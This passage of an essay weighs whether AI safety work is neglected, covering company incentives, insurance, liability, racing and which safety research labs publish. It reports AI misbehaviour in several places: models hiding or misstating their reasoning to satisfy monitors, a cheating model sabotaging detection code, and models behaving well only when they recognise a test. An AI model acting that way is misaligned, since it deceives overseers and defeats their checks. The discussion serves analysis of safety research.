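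The agents could improve the models, though, only because people had already written public benchmarks for the faults. If AI agents can reduce almost any fault that a test can measure, a good test for a fault nobody can yet measure becomes more valuable. Test design therefore complements the agents' work, even though inventing training methods has become a substitute for it.

Checking the agents' research may be another complement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything might still produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next system was aligned, which the paper presents as a greater concern than a failure they knew about. The errors could go unnoticed because alignment includes vague tasks whose results are harder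 to judge than a benchmark score. The more such research the agents produce, the more valuable a reliable way of finding its errors would be.

Shlegeris discusses debate between AI systems in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. Another proposal for the simple version of debate substitutes for work that industry will do anyway. Working out where debate stops being reliable could complement that work, because the answer matters more if companies use the method widely.

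A complement can later become a substitute. Human guidance would once have seemed an obvious complement to the work of AI researchers, but it made no difference on the ten measurable faults. Human checking could also stop making a difference if AI systems learn to find one another's mistakes reliably. Someone choosing a long research career in 2026 has to guess when that will happen.

### When others stay away for good reasons

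Even among substitutes, a low headcount doesn't always mean that an extra person will do a lot of good. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that people who call a problem "neglected" may mean that more resources would make promising work possible, that they care about the problem more than society does, or that few people and little money currently go to it. Oesterheld notes that the last two matter only as clues to the first. They are easier to measure, but it is difficult to estimate from them what extra resources would achieve, because returns diminish at different rates for different problems.

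Suppose two problems look equally important to a donor, but the first receives ten times as much money. By the 1/r rule, a donation to the second does ten times as much good. Now suppose the other funders share the donor's values and know more about both problems. They would move money to wherever it did the most good, until an extra pound did as much good for one problem as for the other. The first problem would then receive ten times as much because it was ten times as promising. If a third problem received nothing, that would probably be because even the first pound would do less good there than an extra pound would elsewhere.

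Real funders are less well informed than those in the example, and they disagree about values, so neglected work usually keeps some of its extra value. But the example shows that anyone who picks an AI safety topic only because company researchers ignore it needs to know why they do. Those researchers can study models that nobody outside has seen, and they may have tried the topic and found nothing useful. They may equally ignore it because it earns no money.

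It is therefore safer to look for problems that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do, such as a difference in values. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a research note by Christiano, argues that if someone cares about an outcome K times more than society does, money spent on it should, all else equal, do K times as much good by their standards as money spent elsewhere.

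The argument assumes that society spends money until an extra dollar gives equal value, by society's standards, wherever it is spent. Suppose society would exchange a basket of ordinary goods for ten units of reduced animal suffering. At the margin, the basket and the ten units then cost about the same. Someone who cares ten times as much about animals values each unit as much as the whole basket, and can buy ten units for the price of one basket.

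The same argument could apply to someone who cares more than most people about future generations and therefore about AI catastrophe. However, 80,000 Hours explains that the relevant comparison is with the marginal funder, the person who cares least about the problem but still thinks it worth paying for. In AI safety, the marginal funder may be another altruist or a worried employee of an AI company, whose values are much closer to the donor's than the average voter's are. K could then be close to 1 for work that such people already fund. The result also applies only to projects that society almost thinks worth funding. A project that society has never seriously considered might be excellent or useless.

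Incentives can also cause neglect that has little to do with the value of the work. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of one company supplying a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it isn't paid for all the benefit its investment creates.

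*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little research into new approaches, because the costs come first and competitors can use many of the results. Public grants are the usual remedy, and charitable grants may be unusually effective here for the same reason.

How long a safety problem stays neglected also depends on why companies ignore it. If they haven't heard of it, a slow takeoff gives them years to find out, and they may start funding work on it soon after altruists do. If solving it would mainly benefit other people, they may keep ignoring it even after they understand it. An altruist who works on the second kind of problem is therefore less likely to be doing work that industry would have done within ten years anyway.

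### When a field is too small

The 1/r rule implies that the first unit of work in an empty field is infinitely valuable, since r starts at zero. *Against neglectedness* makes a similar objection to 80,000 Hours' framework, in which any first contribution is an infinite percentage increase. One reply was that the framework is meant for small additions to existing work, which covers most people's decisions. That seems right, but it means the formula is least reliable for fields with the least existing work, which it rates most highly.

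The EA Forum wiki's entry *Neglectedness* cites a 2020 essay by Saulius Šimčikas, who argued that a cause can be too neglected because someone has to set up a new field before any useful work happens. A commenter on the essay about tractability ran into this problem while looking for ways to help people adapt to extreme heat, and could not find a single organisation working on it to give money to.

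Returns may therefore rise before they fall. Donny Feng, writing on the same forum in April 2026, says many fields follow an S-shaped curve. Early work achieves little because of fixed costs and inexperience, then each addition achieves more as people learn and build on one another's work, and returns diminish only later. His main example is solar power, which attracts enormous investment but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. He argues that more investment in solar also makes earlier investment more useful, for instance by encouraging people to build storage and better grids. A donor who looked only at neglectedness might overlook this effect and choose geothermal power instead.

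*Against neglectedness* makes a stronger objection for problems that pay off only once solved, such as eradicating a disease or, in one of its examples, making advanced AI safe. If a solution requires a fixed amount of work, every hour is equally necessary, so it makes no sense to value the early hours more. Cotton-Barratt starts from the same all-or-nothing threshold but gets diminishing returns because nobody knows how much work the solution requires. The objection is therefore strong for a disease that has almost disappeared, where people can estimate how much work remains, and much weaker for alignment.

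The value of one more person joining a field may rise at first and then fall as the field grows. The first people to join have nobody to train them, nobody experienced to hire and no audience for their results. Joining becomes more valuable as these appear, and less valuable once enough capable people are doing the same work. With about 1,100 people in 2025, AI safety as a whole had probably passed the earliest stage, but some parts of it had not. The 2025 count listed about 120 people at organisations it classed under interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, but only 11 at organisations it classed under AI control, which looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to.

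The count put each organisation in a single category, so it missed people doing control research at organisations in other categories. Still, 11 people could hardly have trained many newcomers, and each capable newcomer who stayed may have made it easier for the next to join. Early researchers can also influence which problems the field studies and what counts as a good solution before companies assign larger teams.

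## Do companies have their own reasons to make AI safe?

The argument for leaving safety work to others assumes that the people who can fix an AI system have reasons to do it. A company's reasons are mostly financial. If its product causes harm, it can be sued, and it can lose customers, staff, investors and insurance cover. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) concluded that AI companies have the same kinds of incentives to build safe products as other companies, but that these incentives appear to be weaker for AI companies.

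### Customers, staff and courts

Customers reward safety when they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, because they can then refuse the unsafe one or pay less for it. Business customers often have to pay for an AI system's mistakes themselves. For example, courts have fined law firms for citing cases that an AI system made up, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). A fined firm will presumably prefer a model that makes up fewer cases, and it can compare models by looking up the cases they cite.

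Few safety properties are easy for customers to check. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which consumers cannot evaluate. Customers can wait to see which products fail, but that doesn't help if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. A law firm that uses an AI research assistant also has no way to find out how the AI would behave if it controlled a power grid, and has little reason to pay someone to investigate.

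A company's reputation affects whom it can hire as well as what it can sell. Skilled researchers can choose between employers, so a company that looks reckless may lose them or have to pay them more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that this resignation and a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made safety dominate public discussion of AI that month.

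Outsiders can learn something from a resignation like Coxon's that they would never learn by using the product. It is less clear that such a resignation harms the employer much. Anthropic filed to go public the following month and has since listed its shares. When researchers leave over safety, the company also loses some of the people most likely to argue for safety internally.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to spend money on preventing harm. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT about his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed features to create psychological dependency. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion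 to settle a copyright claim. EconoFact describes all three cases.

The copyright settlement is by far the largest of these sums, and it has nothing to do with safety. Anthropic faced plaintiffs who could identify both their property and the company that had used it. Harm from unsafe AI may fall on future generations, who can't sue, and it is often harder to trace to one company. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in what they read online, which many companies might contribute to and no single company could fairly be made to pay for.

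### What insurers will cover

In principle, insurance can make a company pay every year for the risk of a lawsuit far in the future, even a 1% risk that it would otherwise ignore. Insurers charge careless clients more and may refuse to cover them until they take precautions.

So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) explains that the broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes only the last of these, and a third applies to claims over a company's products and completed work. More insurers were asking state regulators for permission to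 use the exclusions, but nobody would know how many policies included them until customers renewed.

S&P Global reports that large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, have also asked regulators to let them limit their liability for clients' use of AI systems such as chatbots. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers hadn't addressed AI in their policies by September, so customers could not be sure whether they were covered. By October, brokers were urging businesses to check, according to Recamara (2026) in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*.

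An insurance exclusion gives a business some reason to be careful, since it will have to pay for any excluded accident itself. The business may demand safer products from AI developers, or a promise to cover its losses. But an exclusion applies equally to careful and careless businesses. A premium that fell after a successful safety test would give a business a reason to pay for the test.

Insurers have trouble setting such a premium because they have little reliable data on AI accidents and fear that the losses could be enormous. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, opposed broad exclusions. Doyle said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and that the industry needed to understand how AI risks add up. Insurers rely on their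 clients not all having accidents at once, but if ten thousand businesses use the same model, one fault could lead to ten thousand claims in a week.

The developers themselves are even harder to insure. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter said the true figure was much lower. Dey (2025) summarised the report and said everyone agreed that the cover was far too small for the lawsuits OpenAI might lose. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money in its own insurance company. That would help it pay claims, but no outside insurer would inspect its precautions.

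Insurers may overcome some of these difficulties. They once had similar trouble with hacking, but EconoFact notes that they became better at covering it and at recommending safeguards as incidents accumulated. A slow takeoff would give them time to do the same for common AI failures. A few hundred claims might be enough to price the risk that a chatbot libels someone, but insurers will never have that much data on catastrophes.

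### Investors

Investors should pay less for a company if they expect its products to cause expensive accidents. Securities law helps by requiring companies to describe their risks before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's October 2026 description ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

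Even so, the filing was mainly about what might happen to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus for that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, says Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that the founders will largely control the company through a special share, so outside investors could not easily change its safety policy.

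The risk of extinction gives investors an especially weak reason to avoid a particular company. If AI kills everyone, shares in a more careful company will be worthless too, and so will government bonds. An investor who thinks only about returns can therefore ignore the risk of extinction when choosing between these investments. The risk of a lawsuit that bankrupts one company and spares its competitors affects that company's share price much more.

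### The case that ordinary incentives work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the best-known case for relying on ordinary incentives. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, and think market forces will drive most of this shift because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

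They imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would switch it off and send it back for redesign. Companies give a system more important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that lacked common sense would never be given control of anything dangerous.

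Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars, where they think safety was part of the reason some companies did better than others. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and expanded cautiously, and it had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results, and in 2025 it was about to shut down. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax attitude to safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny, though it was too early to tell how much these would cost the company.

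The comparison involves only four companies, and customers were not the only cause of Cruise's decline. Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing its licence was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo. According to Scientific American, Cruise also had no chief safety officer or effective company-wide system for managing safety, unlike its leading competitors. The prospect of losing money had not been enough to make Cruise careful, although it may have helped the more careful company win.

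Other companies also seem to have learned less from Cruise than they could have. Cruise's crisis began when one of its cars kept moving after hitting a pedestrian. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along the sides of five parked vehicles. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) found in federal records that robotaxis kept driving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets in the two years after Cruise's accident. Competitors can therefore leave a dangerous fault unfixed even when it is public and has ruined another company.

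Waymo is the best example of a company with its own reasons to make AI safe. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* credits it with the best safety results so far, and says it is the only company to publish enough data for a proper comparison with human drivers. In June 2026, after several of its cars malfunctioned on highways, Waymo recalled the software on its whole fleet and suspended highway driving. We would hope for this kind of response from a company whose business depends on passengers' trust and a regulator's permission.

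In older industries, safety often became profitable only after regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor list American clothing factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation as industries in which companies competed by cutting corners, because workers and customers suffered much of the harm and could not easily judge the danger. This competition ended when governments made companies bear the cost of the harm. In aviation, regulators have since held AI to the existing safety standards. These cases give good reason to expect that ordinary institutions can solve such problems, but only weak reason to expect that companies would solve them without new laws.

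Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, where they say the incentives failed. After a car crash, people can usually work out which vehicle was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, so it's difficult to blame any one company.

The two disagree with much of the safety community about misalignment. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect with the help of AI. Their argument depends heavily on whether developers can do this. The paperclip robot fails early because it has no reason to hide how literally it takes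 instructions, but a system that could recognise a test might behave well during it and be given more responsibility as a result.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe some situations in which their optimism about accidents might be wrong. The rewards for AI might be so large that companies race to deploy it despite the usual restraints. A company might also be so big that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, because "it might take down civilization with it". They think the answer is to prevent such concentrations of power and make society more resilient, for example by securing infrastructure against attack.

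By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were giving more attention to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They don't think AI has done this yet, partly because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in an open-ended research test. They still expect AI's effects on society to be limited by how quickly people and organisations change.

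Kapoor and colleagues are confident in institutions but do not conclude that others will do all the necessary work. They treat alignment as one of many defences and call resilience the most neglected. An altruist who accepted their view might leave product reliability to companies and work on, say, protecting hospitals from AI-assisted hackers. AI developers have little reason to pay for a hospital's security, because patients and neighbouring hospitals benefit from it more than any developer does.

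### Why the incentive weakens for catastrophes

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If a company saves $1 million by polluting a river and people downstream lose $10 million, the company has a reason to keep polluting unless someone makes it pay for the damage. Courts can often correct this by ordering compensation, but not when the damage is greater than everything the company owns.

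Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and its next model might cause a disaster costing $1,000 trillion, or several years of world output. A safety measure would lower the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth 0.1% of $1,000 trillion, or $1 trillion, to society. The company can lose at most its own value, so the measure is worth only 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to its owners. If the measure cost $5 billion, a company that cared only about profit would reject it, even though its benefit to society would be 200 times its cost.

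The next table shows the same calculation for disasters of different sizes, on the assumption that courts always make the company pay for as much of the damage as it can afford.

| Cost of the disaster | Value to the company of a 0.1-point cut in risk | Value to society | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
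| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $1,000 trillion | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1% |

The company's interests match society's for disasters that do up to $1 trillion of damage, but it gains no more from preventing a larger disaster than from preventing a $1 trillion one. Ordinary incentives could therefore work very well for preventing car crashes, libel and even large cyberattacks, but do almost nothing to reduce the worst risks.

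Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. A defendant is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order, and Shavell showed that such defendants have too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance. Askell and colleagues apply the point to AI, noting that companies might give too little weight to catastrophes if they can lose no more than they are able to pay. Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at what they invested.

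Governments sometimes deal with judgment-proof companies by making them buy insurance, but an insurer would have to be willing to cover an AI catastrophe. Even if OpenAI really had $300 million of cover, that would be less than a millionth of the $1,000 trillion in damage in the example. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, which would pay for about 0.01% of the damage.

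Even in this example, the company has a large incentive of its own. If it believed in the 0.1-point reduction, it would pay up to $1 billion for it. At $1 million per researcher per year, that would fund 1,000 researcher-years, more than the whole technical safety field did in 2025. If companies spend much less than this on preventing catastrophe, the externality cannot fully explain why. They may think the risk is very small, or not know of any measure that would reliably reduce it.

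People who run companies also care about more than profit. They would suffer in a global catastrophe too, and most would presumably prefer not to cause one. Askell and colleagues think such motives nearly always favour safety, and that assuming pure self-interest is a kind of worst case. But if an executive sincerely believes that competitors are more dangerous, concern for humanity can become a reason to move faster.

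### Racing

Competition can make even cheap safety precautions expensive if they delay a release. Suppose two equally capable companies are about to release similar models, and whichever releases first will earn $100 billion more than the other. If only one company does three months of extra testing, its chance of being first falls from 50% to 40%. This costs it $10 billion on average, ten times what the safety measure above was worth to it. If both companies do the extra testing, each still has a 50% chance of being first and loses only the revenue from the delay.

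Both companies could therefore refuse to wait on their own but support a rule that bound them equally. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They think it is less likely to lead to unsafe products if the companies trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, and lose little when a competitor breaks its word. They also acknowledge that coming first may not be such an advantage, because a company that comes second can learn from the first one's mistakes and copy its research. That would weaken the incentive to rush.

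The leading companies' public positions fit the example fairly well. In its filing, Anthropic commits to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow the development of more powerful AI only if the whole industry does. The company's main plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to competitors if that plan failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Their support for common limits may be sincere, but they give up little by offering it until somebody is ready to enforce the limits.

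### Models that nobody buys

Most of these pressures act on products. If a model is kept for internal use, customers can't pressure the company by refusing to buy it or complaining about how it behaves. Mills reports in the November 2026 article on Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future models internal. Some employees think the safety problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

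A company can still profit from such a model by using it to write software, design experiments or train the next model, and selling only the results. Mills describes a similar proposal, in which companies would keep their strongest systems in-house and give outsiders access to some of the systems' abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. If Anthropic's plan to improve AI with AI succeeds, its own use of its best model may be worth more than any customer's.

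The developer is still an attentive customer for its own model. It has strong reasons to fix a model that ruins its experiments or damages its computers, and it can study the model much more closely than an outside buyer could. But the developer also gains the most from using the model soon, and nobody else can reject it as faulty. Employees told Mills that the strongest models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A developer that wanted a reliable assistant could be satisfied with such a model for some time.

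Narayanan and Kapoor describe companies gradually trusting AI with more consequential tasks as it proves reliable on minor ones. This process also works differently inside an AI lab. A bank can wait until a model has handled thousands of minor tasks elsewhere before trusting it with payments. A lab has to be the first user of its own model, and the work it most wants done, AI research, is among the most consequential. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about companies racing to develop AI than about companies racing to deploy it, but for a model used internally, development and deployment are nearly the same.

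Outsiders do have some power. Unreleased models caused the Hugging Face break-in, and the victim of such an incident can sue or go to the press. Staff can resign or talk to a journalist, as some did to Mills. Investors can ask questions, but they must rely largely on the company for the answers.

In response to the article, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even to its own detriment. As an example, it said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Delays like this set a company back, and they suggest that concern inside a company can lead to some precautions that customers cannot bring about. However, several employees of leading AI companies said their executives no longer appreciated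 how serious the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profit first.

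## Which safety research do companies do, and what do they leave out?

If companies study safety mainly where it is profitable, they should publish most on problems whose solutions also improve their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looks for this pattern in papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers the 80 papers found on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and puts each in the research area it fits best.

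| Research area | Papers | Share | Company interest expected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | 39% | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Stays high |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stays high |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Grows somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Stays low |
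| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Stays low |
| AI control | 0 | 0% | Grows somewhat |

Delaney and colleagues based the forecasts in the last column on companies' incentives. For each area, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful.

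Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, does well on all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at working out what a user wants, so even a company that never thought about catastrophe would use it. Debate between AI systems belongs to the same research area, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put less work into it because it was much further from being useful.

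Model organisms of misalignment do badly on all three. These are simple AI systems that researchers train to deceive or misbehave in order to test safety methods on them, much as biologists study a disease in mice. Customers gain nothing from a deceptive model, and news that a company built one could alarm the public. The research might also give governments evidence for new rules. If the company's products later cause harm, a court may be more likely to find it negligent because it knew about the danger.

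Multi-agent safety deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together. Delaney and colleagues expected this to matter more to companies as they sold more autonomous agents. But when several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it.

Safety by design means looking for training methods that would give stronger theoretical reasons than today's methods do to expect a system to be safe. Finding them could take many years, and the first systems trained this way might be less capable than ordinary ones.

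Interpretability fits the incentives less well. Most customers never see it and its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it was the second-largest area. Anthropic wrote most of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history might explain this better than any incentive that all AI companies share.

A count of papers is also a rough measure of effort. Companies may keep robustness research secret because publishing it could help attackers. The count of zero for multi-agent safety is too low because the search missed relevant work from Google DeepMind. In some cases, the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

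Outsiders may still have something to add in areas where companies publish many papers. Companies have good reasons to develop safety tests, but they also have a reason to develop tests that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore think that governments and philanthropists might usefully support work on evaluations, however much the companies do.

### How the forecasts turned out

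The forecast for model organisms now looks wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. They asked four teams to identify it, and three succeeded. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code meant to detect the cheating. OpenAI published research the same year on models that misbehave in many areas after learning to give bad advice on one narrow subject.

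These examples show that at least two leading companies publish research on model organisms despite the incentives against it, but not what share of company research now goes to such work. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic researchers might continue with the approach anyway, since they had pioneered it.

Multi-agent safety shows less sign of change. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a paper on the possibility that human-level AI will first appear as a network of less capable agents, and on how to make such a network safe. But Google DeepMind was already the most active company in this area in 2024. The forecast may be more accurate here, though a proper test would require repeating the original count.

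The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a longer forecast in 2020. Critch scored how neglected ten research areas were in 2015 and 2020, with 10 as the most neglected, and predicted their scores for 2030. Critch also scored how much each area helps prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, and called all the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Predicted neglect in 2030 | Helpfulness |
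|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training several agents together | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Avoiding side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
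| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Computational social choice studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into one decision. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they make decisions.

Critch expected companies to take care of robustness because they can't sell unreliable products. Advertisers had long paid for research into people's preferences. Critch also expected companies to be interested in interpretability because it helps developers improve their own systems. He thought research on side effects would stay somewhat neglected, partly because the law is better at punishing harm when one party is clearly responsible.

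The areas that Critch expected to be least neglected in 2030 are also the ones Critch rated least helpful. The three with a predicted neglect of 0 or 1 have an average helpfulness of 1.3, while the four with a predicted neglect of 4 or more average 5.5. Interpretability is the main exception, since Critch rated it very helpful and expected industry to want it. If these judgements are roughly right, companies do a lot of safety research, but mostly in the less helpful areas.

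Recent publications fit most of the table. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts safety papers by subject and finds that work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% of papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Critch had predicted that agent foundations would become slightly less neglected, but it became more neglected relative to other subjects. As companies released chatbots, researchers moved towards the problems of chatbots.

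The decline of agent foundations may not be a market failure, however. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of the main proponents of this research, moved away from it because it no longer expected significant results in time. An altruist who took up the research because few others work on it would be disagreeing with some of the people who know it best.

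The number of papers on interpretability and other work on understanding models probably grew, even though their share of safety papers fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The falling share therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the forecast. *Brainrot* (2026) searched conference proceedings for keywords and found about 600 papers on AI safety in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. If a field more than triples while one subject's share falls from 56% to 33%, the number of papers on that subject still nearly doubles. This is only a rough check, because the shares and the totals cover different papers and years.

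*Brainrot* also shows how broad the word "safety" has become. The most common subjects were information hazards, discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use and harmful content came next, with far fewer papers. Most of the growth since 2022 may therefore have little to do with the catastrophes that worry the safety community.

In their forecasts, Critch called multi-agent research well supplied and Delaney and colleagues called it neglected, but the forecasts don't conflict because they cover different research. Critch meant all research on training agents to interact, which companies want because it makes the agents more capable. Delaney and colleagues meant research on the dangers of such interaction. A company can employ many experts on making agents cooperate and very few on stopping them from colluding.

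### Research on products in use

Neither forecast covers much of what happens after a company releases a model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, with the help of an AI model.

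By this measure, companies cared slightly more about safety than universities did, since it made up 16% of their papers and 12% of the universities'. However, only 67 of 1,527 company papers, or about 4%, dealt with areas where products in use might do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The universities' share was 6%. (These figures divide each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each.)

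Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities published 53. On behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, companies published 6 papers and the universities published 16. None of these behavioural papers covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although parents had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI for allegedly encouraging teenagers to harm themselves.

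Companies wrote 30% of all the papers in the collection but 46% of those on accuracy, which covers made-up facts, coding errors and similar faults. They published 24 papers on it, almost as many as the universities' 28. We would expect the market to work best on accuracy, because business customers can check it.

The lack of research on other harms is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies will deal with whatever goes visibly wrong. They may be fixing these problems without publishing anything. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to testing and users' experience, and some evidence suggests that companies, especially Google DeepMind, published less in 2024 than in 2023. But companies also have a legal reason not to publish, because a detailed study of how a product harms people would help anyone suing over it.

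Either way, outsiders can't easily take over the work, because they would need the companies' records of how people use the products. Data and researchers are complements here, and the data are scarcer, so one more university researcher might achieve little on chatbot addiction without those records, even though hardly anyone has studied it. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving approved researchers protected access to the records, with legal safeguards for companies that share them.

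Delaney and colleagues found that companies do little research on long-term alternatives to current AI, and Strauss and colleagues found little on the effects of current products. Most company research is about how a model behaves in the laboratory before its release. Companies also have a strong influence on other researchers, with their papers averaging 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers.

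Strauss and colleagues probably missed some relevant papers, because they searched for work on high-risk areas by looking for particular words in titles and abstracts. A paper on emotional dependence would not count if its title and abstract had no words like "addictive". The difference between 4% and 6% is too small to show that universities have much better priorities.

### Safety that comes with capability

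Some safety problems might shrink without anyone working on them. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, tested this on dozens of language models. It combined each model's results on knowledge and reasoning tests into one general capability score, then checked how closely this score tracked the model's results on safety benchmarks.

Scores on many safety benchmarks rose as models became more capable. One of these benchmarks asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A model with more knowledge will usually do better on it, whether or not its developer has tried to make it honest. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present this kind of improvement as progress on safety. Other problems didn't improve in the same way. For example, more capable models weren't reliably less likely to flatter users, and they had more knowledge that could help someone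 build a weapon.

If a safety score rises with every new model, a researcher who raises it by a few points this year may only be achieving a gain that would have come slightly later anyway. The same effort would probably do more good on a problem that stays the same or gets worse as models improve.

The correlation doesn't prove that the improvement happened without extra safety work, though. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two. Scores might also rise because models have become better at recognising tests and behave better in them than elsewhere, in which case a high score could mean either that a problem has gone away or that it has become harder to detect.

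### How much effort goes into safety

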